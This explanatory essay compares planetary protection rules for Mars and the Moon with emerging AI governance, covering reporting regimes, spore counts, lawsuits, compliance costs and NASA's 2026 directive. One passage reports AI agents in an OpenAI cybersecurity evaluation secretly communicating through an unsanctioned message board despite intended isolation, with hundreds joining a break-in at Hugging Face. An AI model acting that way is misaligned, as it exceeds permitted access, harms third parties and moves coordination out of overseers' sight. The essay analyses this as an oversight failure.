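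This reverses the burden of proof in COSPAR's rule for icy worlds, because the State Department or NASA would have to show that a risk is serious. Estimates of the chance that Earth microbes would grow on Mars differ so widely that an official who relied on a high one could have trouble convincing the Secretary.

The certificate has not changed the law. The Office of Space Commerce invited companies to express interest by 5 October 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). Its director, Taylor Jordan, had told a House subcommittee in July that the office might need additional powers to close the gap completely. Freeman's *Cleared for Launch* (2026) adds that the process appears to circumvent the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

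Other American regulators were narrowing their reviews in 2026. The FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 environmental laws for some space licences, as described in Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). The FCC authorised a satellite designed to reflect sunlight towards the Earth. It did not resolve wider objections, including the satellite's effect on astronomy, and considered the satellite's purpose to be outside its jurisdiction.

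A voluntary certificate is likely to attract the companies that expect to pass. A company planning to land a dirty spacecraft near Martian ice could use the traditional licences instead. An AI provider that stays out of the EU's Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act, but an American company that declines the space certificate has no equivalent duty covering what it does after launch.

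### From AI promises to legal duties

The EU's approach most resembles NASA's chain of documents. The AI Act creates the duty, and the Code of Practice, or later a harmonised standard, describes how to fulfil it. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

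California's SB 53 makes companies' own promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This quickly turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, since legislators don't have to agree on thresholds, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can change its framework without anyone's consent if it publishes the new version with a justification. The equivalent at NASA would be a project that had to follow its implementation plan but could write the plan without the planetary protection officer.

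Governments can also bind companies by contract. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts were to make suppliers pay for removing their models if the government cancelled because they had broken those terms. A large customer can impose such conditions quickly and without new legislation, and a government could use the same method to require outside capability evaluations or access for inspectors.

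Procurement rules bind only companies that want the contract, and the next administration can change the terms. A government could also attach safety conditions to other things that developers need, such as public money for data centres, much as NASA attaches planetary protection conditions to the use of its antennas. But the richest developers, which build the most capable models, could most easily do without the help.

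### Why companies can't simply agree on limits

AI companies would risk violating American antitrust law if they instead agreed among themselves not to build or release models above a certain capability. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement, because customers would wait longer for better products.

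Good intentions are not a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition was unsafe.

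On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

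The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives can reach the same opinion separately, and saying so in public is not in itself a conspiracy. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid the detailed discussions needed for a shared limit. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

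COSPAR's Panel doesn't have this problem, because it consists mainly of scientists and representatives of space agencies, not companies that sell competing flights. If SpaceX and Blue Origin privately agreed to limit how many landers they send to Mars, they could face the same accusation as the AI companies.

The law allows each company to set a limit for itself, and companies may jointly ask a government to impose one on all of them. They can also develop common tests with less legal risk, especially if outsiders take part and each company remains free to decide what to do with the results. Industry could therefore help design capability evaluations while a public body sets the threshold, because companies would then be obeying a legal limit rather than conspiring to adopt one.

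### Who could refuse a release

Permission and supervision are in different hands in each system:

| Activity | Who can refuse beforehand | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Mars lander | NASA's safety chief and Administrator | NASA, if it still controls the spacecraft |
| Private American lander | the FAA, on general grounds | no agency with clear authority over work on the surface |
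| AI model in the EU | the developer | the European Commission |
| AI model in California | the developer | the attorney general, if the developer breaks the law |

The EU and California intervene too late for some dangers. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies of published weights. Public institutes such as AISI test models before release and have the technical skill to advise against a release, but they can't block it. The Commission has legal powers over providers, so the EU could require them to get the Commission's approval before releasing models in the strictest category. Other governments would need to give this power to a testing institute or to a regulator advised by one.

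A government regulator would also have conflicts of interest. NASA's Administrator wants missions to succeed, and a government that hopes to lead in AI may not want to hold back its strongest company. One safeguard is to require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it approves a model against its own testers' advice, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

An AI regulator would need a deadline, as in the Commerce proposal, because a slow review could block a model without anyone having to justify a refusal. The standard should specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Approval could be automatic for a model in a light category, but the developer of a model in the strictest category should have to wait, since a mistaken approval could be impossible to reverse.

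## Reporting and the compliance record

The officials who approve a Mars lander can see its spore counts before launch, but other governments and the biologists who will later search Mars for life depend on what the operator tells them. COSPAR asks operators to share their planetary protection plan with its Panel before launch. Within six months of launch, they should report the procedures and calculations they used, and within a year of the mission's end, they should report which parts of the target they may have contaminated. COSPAR only "recommends" these steps and has no penalty for an operator that skips one.

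### What the reports contain and when they arrive

For a Mars lander, COSPAR asks the operator to report the estimated number of spores at launch, the counting method and the statistical uncertainty. The operator should also identify the microbes likely to be on board, explain how it cleaned or sterilised the hardware, and record where every major part of the spacecraft ended up. A biologist who later finds bacteria in Martian soil could use this information to locate the nearest wreck and check whether technicians had found the same species on it before launch.

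The reports are less useful for stopping the launch of a contaminated lander, since nobody can clean it six months after launch. The evidence that a lander meets its limits goes into a pre-launch report, which COSPAR treats as internal mission documentation and does not necessarily expect to receive. Outsiders who want to object before launch may therefore see only the plan, which describes what the team intends to do.

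The deadline for the final report depends on when a mission ends. The Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012 and was still working thirteen years later, so NASA's final report on what it may have contaminated could come decades after the landing.

California's SB 53 has shorter deadlines. A large developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, and it normally has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A report published on the day of deployment gives outsiders no time to object before deployment. But a developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, so criticism a week later may do some good.

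### Who has reported

COSPAR keeps the reports in an open repository, but there appears to be no published tally of how many missions filed each report on time. *Planetary Protection Requirements for Robotic and Human Missions* credits NASA with complying on more than 250 missions since the space age began. That total must include many missions that needed little more than paperwork to comply, so it is weak evidence about compliance by Mars landers.

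NASA's reports to COSPAR on individual missions are better evidence. A 2004 report, *MGS, MCO, MPL, and Mars Odyssey*, covers two successful Mars orbiters, as well as an orbiter, a lander and two small probes that all failed in 1999. Failed missions are especially important to report because a spacecraft that breaks up can release microbes from its interior. For a COSPAR meeting in 2022, NASA (2022) prepared a report on its missions' compliance status and what had changed since earlier reports. In January 2026, NASA (2026) told the Panel that it had completed its launch and post-launch reporting for ESCAPADE, a pair of Mars orbiters launched two months earlier.

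These reports come from an agency with its own planetary protection staff, so they are a poor guide to how operators without such staff behave. In February 2018 SpaceX tested its Falcon Heavy rocket by sending a sports car into an orbit that crosses Mars's. Space.com columnist Leonard David reported that the National Academies knew of no planetary protection consultation before the launch. The foundation that put tardigrades on Beresheet disclosed them only after the lander crashed. A reader of COSPAR's repository could not notice either omission.

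The Seoul signatories' promise is easier to check because they agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all among the twenty signatories. The commitments cover only frontier models, so some of the other eight may not have needed to publish one. Inflection AI, for example, had largely stopped competing to build the most capable models. But nobody is responsible for granting exemptions, so the count does not show whether a company without a framework stopped building frontier models or ignored its promise.

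*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a SaferAI study, graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical risk tolerance or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Failing to specify when they would pause is the more serious failure under the Seoul commitments, because the companies had promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

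A company could reasonably object to some of SaferAI's criteria, which no signatory had agreed to meet. However, SaferAI found that a company could score 52 per cent by copying the best existing practice among the twelve on each point. Criteria that nobody knows how to meet therefore do not fully explain the low scores.

Companies have also been late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary that includes safety information, about three weeks later. Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, while the company maintained that it was keeping them. The commitments don't specify a number of days, so both sides could defend their position. COSPAR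 gives operators a generous six months, but the fixed deadline makes it clear whether they have missed it.

### Spore counts and their limits

Technicians ran thousands of assays on the Viking landers during assembly, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*. *Microbiological Profiles of the Viking Spacecraft*, a 1977 paper by Puleo and colleagues, reports that before heating, the first lander averaged about 160 spores per square metre and the second 97. Both averages were well below the level of 300 that COSPAR later adopted.

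NASA published Curiosity's results in a fact sheet, and Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) report those for Perseverance, for which technicians collected more than 16,000 samples:

| What the limit covers | Limit | Curiosity, launched 2011 | Perseverance, launched 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| landed hardware | 300,000 spores | 56,400 | 38,600 |
| whole flight system | 500,000 spores | 278,000 | 373,000 |

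Both rovers met both limits, but by very different margins. Perseverance's landed hardware would exceed its limit only if the true number of spores were almost eight times the estimate. The whole flight system would exceed its limit with an underestimate of about a third.

The total for the flight system includes spores that might be inside hardware expected to break open on impact, such as Curiosity's heat shield and descent stage. Perseverance came closest to the limit on this total, which was probably the spore figure that depended most on assumptions, because NASA calculates part of it from standard spore densities.

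NASA set a separate limit for the Perseverance rover. NASA JPL's *Biological Cleanliness* gives it as 41,000 spores, and the rover launched with about 15,000. The European rover Rosalind Franklin, which will look for signs of life, has a much stricter limit of 0.03 spores per square metre for the parts that handle samples. This limit is too low to check by swabbing.

All these figures come from the organisations that wanted to launch, though at NASA the planetary protection officer's staff also take samples. Wide margins make this self-reporting easier to accept. A team would have to be very careless or very dishonest to report 56,400 spores when the real number was above 300,000. Results under AI frameworks can fall much closer to the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic's figures put it at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, close enough that an ordinary disagreement about the method could change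 whether the threshold had been crossed. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring a developer to act at, say, 1.5 unless it can show that its measurement error is small.

### The Soviet landers

The Soviet Union reached the surface of Mars before the United States. In late 1971 its Mars 2 lander crashed, and Mars 3 touched down but stopped transmitting within about two minutes. In 1974 Mars 6 lost contact during its descent and then reached the surface. Under COSPAR's 1969 target, the Soviet Union had to keep the combined chance of its missions contaminating the planet within its share, 4.4 in 10,000.

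Soviet scientists said they had sterilised the landers with heat, gas or radiation, depending on the part, and they published descriptions of their methods. But no foreign biologist could swab a lander or watch the technicians, so Western scientists had to decide how much to trust the descriptions. The crash made that decision more important, because even a lander with a clean exterior may contain living microbes, which a crash could release.

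Article IX allows a state to request consultations if it believes another state's activity could cause harmful interference, but no state is known to have done so over these landers. The published record would look much the same whether the landers stayed well within the Soviet share or exceeded it many times over, so they should be classed as unverified missions rather than violations.

In July 2026 ESA published its first planetary protection handbook, which gives guidance on verifying compliance and is meant to make verification more transparent. An outsider who knows the method can at least judge whether a reported count is plausible.

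METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave the public more information than Western scientists had in 1971, but not enough to check the result. The evaluators saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They also estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR concluded that Anthropic's own August report had understated the acceleration, which readers of that report could not have discovered without access to the internal data.

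Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its concern that the evidence would help other developers is plausible, since faster progress elsewhere would also be a safety problem, but the same concern could justify withholding almost anything worth knowing about the speed of AI research. Readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and trust that Anthropic removed only what it had to.

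A regulator could keep the redactions and still reduce the trust required by giving a second evaluator the same access and asking for an independent estimate. It could also let the first evaluator publish a list, in general terms, of the redactions it considered unnecessary. Space agencies have less need for such arrangements because a spore count reveals little that a competitor could use.

### The Apollo quarantine

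NASA planned to isolate the first astronauts to walk on the Moon, along with their capsule and samples, until scientists were satisfied that they carried nothing dangerous. The astronauts' quarantine was to last 21 days after they left the lunar surface. Few scientists expected life on the Moon, but a mistake could have affected the whole Earth.

The first break in containment came within minutes of Apollo 11's return in July 1969, when recovery swimmers opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific so that the crew could put on isolation suits and climb into a raft. Lunar dust floating in the cabin could then reach the air and the sea. NASA could have lifted the closed capsule onto the ship with the men inside, but it worried that an accident during the lift would endanger them.

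In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot used NASA's records to reconstruct the quarantine and concluded that it would probably not have contained a lunar organism. Equipment in the purpose-built laboratory in Houston leaked, and two dozen workers were exposed to lunar material and had to be quarantined. Degroot found that officials had known about serious weaknesses in the system while assuring the public that it would work.

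Scientists exposed animals, plants and cell cultures to the lunar samples and found no sign of an infectious organism. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971. The good outcome is not evidence that the containment worked, because the Moon was lifeless and Earth would have been safe anyway.

AI developers can easily draw the same false comfort from their own records. A company may have released ten models without a catastrophe because its safeguards were good, or because none of the ten could have caused one. The record is reassuring about a more capable eleventh model only if the first explanation is correct. Engineers can test a biological laboratory's containment by releasing a harmless tracer inside and checking for it outside. Similarly, a developer can plant a harmless but forbidden task inside its systems and see whether the monitors catch it. This would test the safeguards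 even if the current model is harmless.

### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA's plan for Curiosity called for sterile drill bits in a sealed box that the rover would open only on Mars. Before launch, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill so the rover could drill even if a rough landing damaged the bit-changing mechanism. The bits also missed a final cleaning step. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, learned of this shortly before the launch in November 2011, when it was too late to restore the original plan.

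The practical risk was small. The mission had to avoid any site known to have water or ice within a metre of the surface, and its scientists had concluded that Gale Crater, the landing site, had no ice that the bits could reach. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, Conley thought this made the unsterilised bits more reasonable, but she also wanted to prevent a similar process failure in future.

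The mission went ahead despite the breach, but the Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that Conley had it reclassified so that the rover could touch Mars only where there was no ice or water. This restriction became a problem a few years later, when orbital images showed dark streaks on slopes within a few kilometres of the rover's planned route. Some scientists thought salty water might be causing them, so NASA had to consider how close the rover could safely drive.

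Curiosity's spore count was more than 80 per cent below its surface limit, but the count would not reveal that the rover's team had departed from the approved procedure on the parts designed to enter Martian rock. A lander can meet a numerical limit for the whole spacecraft and still carry a small number of microbes where they pose the greatest contamination risk.

The engineers acted because they feared a sterile drill might be useless, not to save money on cleaning. Nobody required them to discuss that trade-off with the planetary protection officer while there was still time. AI developers face similar choices shortly before a release, such as when a safety filter blocks too many legitimate requests and the product team wants to loosen it. A company could require its software to notify the safety officer whenever someone changes a safeguard on a model that has already passed its review.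 The officer might well agree to the change, as Conley might have, but would know about it before release.

### Breaches without damage, and damage without breaches

None of these cases is evidence that anyone contaminated Mars or the Earth. A clean record doesn't show that no contamination occurred, either, because COSPAR's limits allow living spores to reach Mars. Curiosity could deliver tens of thousands of them without breaking any limit. No later mission has returned to its landing site, or to the Viking sites, to find out whether the spores had any effect.

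Even direct evidence of contamination can be wrong, and the best-known case of forward contamination may have been a false positive. In 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts removed a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for two and a half years. A laboratory on Earth then grew a common human bacterium from foam inside the camera, and for decades people cited this as proof that microbes could survive on the Moon. In 2011 John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, and two colleagues reviewed photographs and records of the work and concluded that the bacterium had more likely got into the sample in the laboratory, where the staff's clothing and methods would not meet modern standards.

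Damage from AI can be much easier to see. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

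California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the case goes to trial, a court will have to consider what OpenAI knew about the risk and what precautions it should have taken. No court has considered these questions for planetary protection. COSPAR's Panel and the space agencies judge precautions mostly in advance, whereas the California court would already know that OpenAI's had failed.

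A lawsuit has some advantages over voluntary reporting. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and its employees to testify under oath, whereas COSPAR can only request information. The possibility of a trial also gives every developer a reason to keep records of its decisions, although it may lead lawyers to discourage candid records.

But a court usually needs an injury, and a case like the drill bits would never reach one. Nobody could show that one unsterilised bit had harmed another country's science, or say how much money would compensate for it. The worst AI accidents, such as a pandemic, would do more damage than a company could pay for. Lawsuits are therefore most useful for moderate harm to an identifiable victim, such as a break-in at another company.

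The court will also need a measure of what counts as adequate, which an accepted technical standard for isolating agents during tests would provide. Without one, each side will probably call experts who disagree about what a careful developer would have done, and the judge or jury will in effect write a small part of the standard in hindsight. Other developers would learn from the ruling only after running their own tests for months or years without it.

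### What compliance costs

ESA began planning a long-term programme of exploration in the 2000s, and it debated with its member states whether to attempt missions that needed Category IV precautions at all. Some people objected that planetary protection was expensive. Sinibaldi (2026), in *Testing the hypothesis*, tested that belief by interviewing mission teams and studying their records. He counted facilities, staff, supplies and changes to design or operations:

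| Mission | Estimated cost of planetary protection |
|---|---|
| Categories I and II | no dedicated staff or facilities |
| Mars orbiters | a small part of the usual trajectory work |
| JUICE, to Jupiter's icy moons | well below 1 per cent of mission cost |
| Mars landers | up to about 5 per cent |
| Beagle 2, a Mars lander launched in 2003 | perhaps 10 to 15 per cent |

More than half of the cost for landers went on facilities and new methods. Beagle 2 was expensive because Europe had no assembly hall clean enough for a Mars lander and had to build one. ESA could not spread that cost over later missions because the hall was too small for the ExoMars rover and its owners closed it. JUICE needed new software to calculate its chance of hitting a moon, which took less than one person-year of extra work. Later missions to icy worlds should need less.

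Planetary protection for the Mars landers still required a lot of labour. Seven engineers and six laboratory technicians worked on it at various stages of the 2016 ExoMars mission, and laboratories ran 3,236 spore assays. Rosalind Franklin and the module that will carry it to Mars have needed about 12,205 assays.

If the same five per cent applied to Curiosity, which cost $2.5 billion, it would come to $125 million. But Sinibaldi points out that planetary protection costs less than a scientific instrument, and that some of the work would be necessary anyway. A spacecraft looking for organic molecules has to be clean or its results will be worthless, and JUICE needed most of its protective measures to survive Jupiter's radiation.

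ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi from publishing absolute costs, so an outsider can't recalculate the percentages. According to the Open University's *OU researchers lead international advances in planetary protection*, he is ESA's planetary protection officer and did the study as a doctoral student. He has a professional interest in a low figure, but also access to records that a neutral economist would struggle to obtain. His higher estimate for Beagle 2 suggests that he didn't just choose the numbers that suited him.

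The larger difficulty is that none of his landers was built to enter a special region. Fairén and colleagues, in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, argue that cleaning a spacecraft for such places is very expensive. They cite an earlier study in which most spacecraft designers thought it would be extraordinarily expensive to make modern electronics withstand Viking's heat treatment. Rummel and Conley disagreed about the cost. Fairén and colleagues replied that if the cost really was low, somebody needed to explain why no mission since Viking had gone to Mars to look for living organisms.

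There may be other reasons, such as Viking's discouraging results or scientists' preference for studying geology first. But the reply exposes a bias in the cost figures. If strict rules make some missions too expensive to propose, a study of compliance costs will leave those missions out. Missions that are never proposed can't produce violations either, so an agency can have a perfect record partly because it avoids places where compliance would be hard.

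Low cost therefore only partly explains why agencies comply. It explains why they accept clean rooms and spore counts, especially when their own scientists want clean instruments. It does not explain Curiosity or Apollo, where following the procedure would have raised the risk of a broken drill or an injured crew, and the people in charge put the mission first.

Delay is the burden most likely to cause similar trouble for AI developers. A single attempt at AISI's hardest hacking test cost a few hundred dollars with OpenAI's newest models, a trivial amount for a company that spends billions on computing. Waiting a month for the results while a competitor releases its own model could cost far more. A regulator that wants developers to comply should find out how many days each requirement adds to a release, as well as how much it costs. It could then reduce the delay by building shared test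 facilities before the models are ready, with enough capacity for the next generation as well as the present one.

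## Revising the rules under new science and commercial pressure

COSPAR has kept the same spore limits for ordinary Mars landers since the 1990s, but it has changed many of the rules around them. In 2002 it tightened the rules for parts of Mars, and in 2021 it relaxed them for most of the Moon. On 29 September 2026 its Panel endorsed a way for Mars missions to bypass the spore limits, and NASA's administrator ordered a similar change the same day. New evidence drove some of these revisions more than others, and their supporters had different reasons each time.

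### Special regions on Mars

In 2000, images from the American orbiter Mars Global Surveyor showed gullies that water appeared to have cut recently. Two years later, the Mars Odyssey orbiter detected large amounts of ice just below the surface at high latitudes. Both discoveries made it more plausible that Earth microbes could grow somewhere on Mars. In 2002, COSPAR introduced special regions, where a lander must meet the limit of 30 spores even if it isn't looking for life.

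The first definition had no numbers. Expert groups later reduced it to two conditions that a place must meet at the same time, which are enough warmth and enough available water for an Earth microbe to reproduce. Scientists express available water as "water activity", which is 1 for pure water and lower for brines and dry soil. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, list the values that successive groups chose:

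| Year | Coldest known growth | Temperature limit | Lowest known water activity for growth | Water activity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | −15°C | −20°C | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 2010 | −15°C | −25°C | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | −18°C | −23°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | −18°C | −28°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |

Between 2006 and 2015 the temperature limit fell by eight degrees, although the lowest temperature at which organisms were known to grow fell by only three. The other five degrees came from a wider safety margin, which reflects how cautious the experts wanted to be. The safety margin for water activity has shrunk, because biologists had found growth at 0.585 by 2017 and COSPAR left the limit at 0.5.

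An AI standard could list its thresholds in the same form, with the best test result so far in one column and the safety margin in another. If a company then raised the threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards, outsiders could tell whether it had new evidence or had just accepted a smaller margin.

The 2002 rule mostly served astrobiologists, who wanted the most promising places on Mars to stay clean until they could study them. It placed little burden on the agencies at the time because they could land elsewhere. Doran and Olson-Francis note that in 2006 the National Research Council considered all of Mars special, which would have meant stricter cleaning for every lander. COSPAR instead used numerical limits, which left most of the planet under the ordinary rules.

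### The Moon in 2021

After the Apollo samples proved very dry, COSPAR judged the Moon to be of no biological interest and placed it in Category I. Later evidence of ice in permanently shadowed craters led COSPAR to move the Moon to Category II in 2008, after which landers needed an inventory of their organic materials. Space Daily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021) describes a compromise the Panel recommended in May 2021, under which only landers bound for the shadowed craters or the poles would still need the full inventory. The polar areas, south of 79°S and north of 86°N, cover about 1 per cent of the Moon's surface.

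A lander going anywhere else had to list only the organic products that its propulsion system might release. The Panel kept the requirement for these products because exhaust gas can drift through the Moon's extremely thin atmosphere, reach the protected ice in a shadowed crater far from the landing site, and freeze there. Solid materials, such as a plastic bracket, stay at the landing site.

The people who wanted simpler rules also had an interest in the result. In 2021 NASA was paying several companies to deliver equipment to the Moon, and it had already relaxed its own lunar rules in July 2020, ten months before the Panel acted. COSPAR's president, Lennard Fisk, described its wider programme of revisions as "relaxing requirements" in line with the latest evidence. But the Panel also considered a survey of the scientific community and reports from American and European advisory groups,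 and the change gave up very little protection because neither version of the rules stopped anyone from landing anywhere on the Moon.

AI standards could similarly relax requirements for models that can't contribute to a particular harm. A model that only forecasts the weather doesn't need a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen. The exemption would have to end if the developer combined the model with a general-purpose one, since the combined system might be able to provide that help.

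### Crews and very large landers

The spore limits for Mars assume that the number of microbes on a spacecraft won't rise after launch. That is false if people are aboard, so a crewed ship could meet any limit on launch day and exceed it before reaching Mars. *Moon-to-Mars* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) describes crews as "biogenerators" and a fixed limit as inappropriate, because human spaceflight hardware leaks even when it works normally.

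COSPAR has had guidelines for crewed missions since 2008. They call for a quarantine capability, for robots to examine an unfamiliar site before people enter it, and for one crew member to take primary responsibility for planetary protection on board. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry, 2024) considers such guidelines insufficient for designing a spacecraft. For example, an engineer can't work out from them how much air an airlock may leak.

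NASA, COSPAR and others held workshops between 2015 and 2022 to list what engineers still needed to know. Participants preferred to leave rubbish on the Martian surface rather than bury it, because ultraviolet light would kill microbes that leaked out. They wanted the containers to last at least 50 years, but couldn't agree on whether crews should sterilise the rubbish first. They also lacked measurements of how Martian winds carry microbes, which only new instruments on Mars can provide. They assumed in their planning that scientists would already have examined samples from Mars without finding life, but no spacecraft has yet brought samples back.

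The cap on total spores is the obstacle for large robotic landers. NASA considers it unsuitable for spacecraft with a surface area above about 1,500 square metres. The upper stage of SpaceX's Starship, which the company wants to land on Mars, is about 50 metres tall and 9 metres across. The side of a cylinder that size has an area of about 1,400 square metres, not counting the inside.

SpaceX would therefore benefit from a different rule, but it was far from the only interested party. When NASA briefed the Panel in January 2026, Benardini and colleagues opened with the new administrator's objectives and a presidential order on "American Space Superiority", which calls for expanding human reach in space. Some scientists wanted a change too. In December 2025 a National Academies committee made the "evolution" of planetary protection guidelines the first of its four recommendations for sending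 people to Mars, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy* (2025). The committee thought the existing guidelines would limit astronauts' search for life. One of its proposed campaigns would drill 2 to 5 kilometres down, where liquid water may exist.

The National Academies' standing committee on planetary protection met the same week and accepted the need for a "paradigm shift" towards performance-based rules (National Academies, *CoPP Meeting December 2025*, 2025). A performance-based rule sets an outcome, such as a maximum probability of contamination, and lets the operator show how they will achieve it. The spore limits are prescriptive because they set the level of cleanliness itself.

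### The administrator's "original" limit

On 29 September 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, ordered the agency to immediately begin returning to "the original performance‑based probabilistic limit" of 1 in 10,000 per mission. Missions actively searching for life keep their existing requirements. The planetary protection officer was to recommend wider changes by December, after consulting international partners "as appropriate". Isaacman wanted NASA to "explore faster" and prepare for human missions, according to the text Cowing reproduced.

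In Isaacman's account, COSPAR set the limit in the 1960s for the chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could "survive and proliferate". COSPAR's 1964 limit had the same number but covered a different event:

| Rule | Maximum probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| COSPAR, 1964 | 1 in 10,000 per lander | a single living organism is aboard |
| NASA, for Viking in 1975 | 1 in 10,000 per launch | the mission contaminates Mars |
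| COSPAR's policy, January 2026 | 1 in 1,000 over the period of biological exploration | a planet becomes contaminated |
| Isaacman's directive, September 2026 | 1 in 10,000 per mission | Earth life that could survive and multiply reaches the target |
| COSPAR Panel's proposal, September 2026 | 1 in 10,000 per mission over 50 years | a contamination event on Mars |

The 1964 limit allowed roughly one living organism for every 10,000 landers. An ordinary lander today may have 300,000 spores on its surfaces, three billion times as many. Even the heated Viking landers, with about 30 spores each, would have exceeded the 1964 limit. Isaacman's rule is much closer to the one NASA used for Viking.

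Isaacman was more accurate when he traced the number to the limits of sterilisation technology, since Jaffe had based it on those limits. A rule can be sensible even if the history given for it is wrong, but calling it a "return" makes it seem to need less justification than a new rule would.

Isaacman also wrote that NASA was at the end of "the original 50-year" period of biological exploration. COSPAR's policy gives each Mars mission its own 50 years from launch, so a lander launched in 2030 would have to meet the limit until 2080. According to Doran and Olson-Francis, the period was 20 years in the early 1960s because planners expected 100 missions to Mars in that time. More than 60 have since launched, about 24 have got near the planet, and ten have landed softly. If the period is meant to give biologists a certain number of missions, they have had far fewer than planned.

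The directive is also unclear about how the threshold will change. Isaacman says he aims to "further reduce this threshold" as science and NASA's goals allow. Reducing a maximum probability makes a rule stricter, but the directive is about moving away from burdensome procedures. An AI company that revises its framework could avoid both kinds of confusion by publishing the old and new wording side by side, with an example of a model that passes one version and fails the other.

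### The Panel's alternative to counting spores

Cowing reported that the Panel consulted for about a year, including at COSPAR's 2026 assembly in Florence, before endorsing its own proposal. It was therefore not improvising a response to the directive, although NASA had been asking it for a performance-based rule since at least January. When Doran and Olson-Francis, who both serve on the Panel, presented the idea, they described its purpose as making room for "creative solutions to accommodate crewed missions".

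Keeping the spore limits as an alternative helps agencies that have no modelling team. But a mission would presumably choose whichever method was easier to pass, so the Panel's two methods protect Mars equally well only if the modelling method is as strict as the spore limits.

COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve the proposal. On 2 November COSPAR still listed the policy version that the Bureau had approved a year earlier, and by early December there appeared to be no public record of a decision on the proposal. The Bureau may have decided without announcing it, since COSPAR sometimes publishes a policy months after approving it.

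Meanwhile, in late August, NASA advertised for outside experts to join its review team, M-FORCE, which would reassess the chances that microbes are released, survive and grow on Mars. The review covered orbiters and ordinary landers, but not landers that look for life or enter special regions. NASA planned the work for September to November and promised to publish the final report.

*M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members, including specialists in Martian geology and microbial ecology and a law professor, David Fidler. As of the end of October, they were due to give their findings to Isaacman "in the coming weeks", and NASA would release them once approved. Neither those findings nor the recommendations due in December appeared to be public by 5 December.

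Isaacman chose the limit before M-FORCE had finished estimating whether missions could meet it. That sequence is defensible, because how much risk to accept is a political choice, separate from the scientific estimate of the probability of growth. But he also made the limit NASA's baseline immediately, so engineers must use old values or their own until the new estimates are ready. The old values for different parts of Mars differ by a factor of a thousand.

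### What scientists have learned about growth

Scientists know much more about Mars than they did when COSPAR gave up the probability calculation in 1984. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorates, salts that can keep water liquid far below 0°C but become more lethal to bacteria under ultraviolet light. Edgard Rivera-Valentín and colleagues calculated in 2020 that such brines could form over about 40 per cent of the Martian surface, for up to six hours at a time. But the brines would be colder than about −48°C, too cold for any known Earth organism to reproduce.

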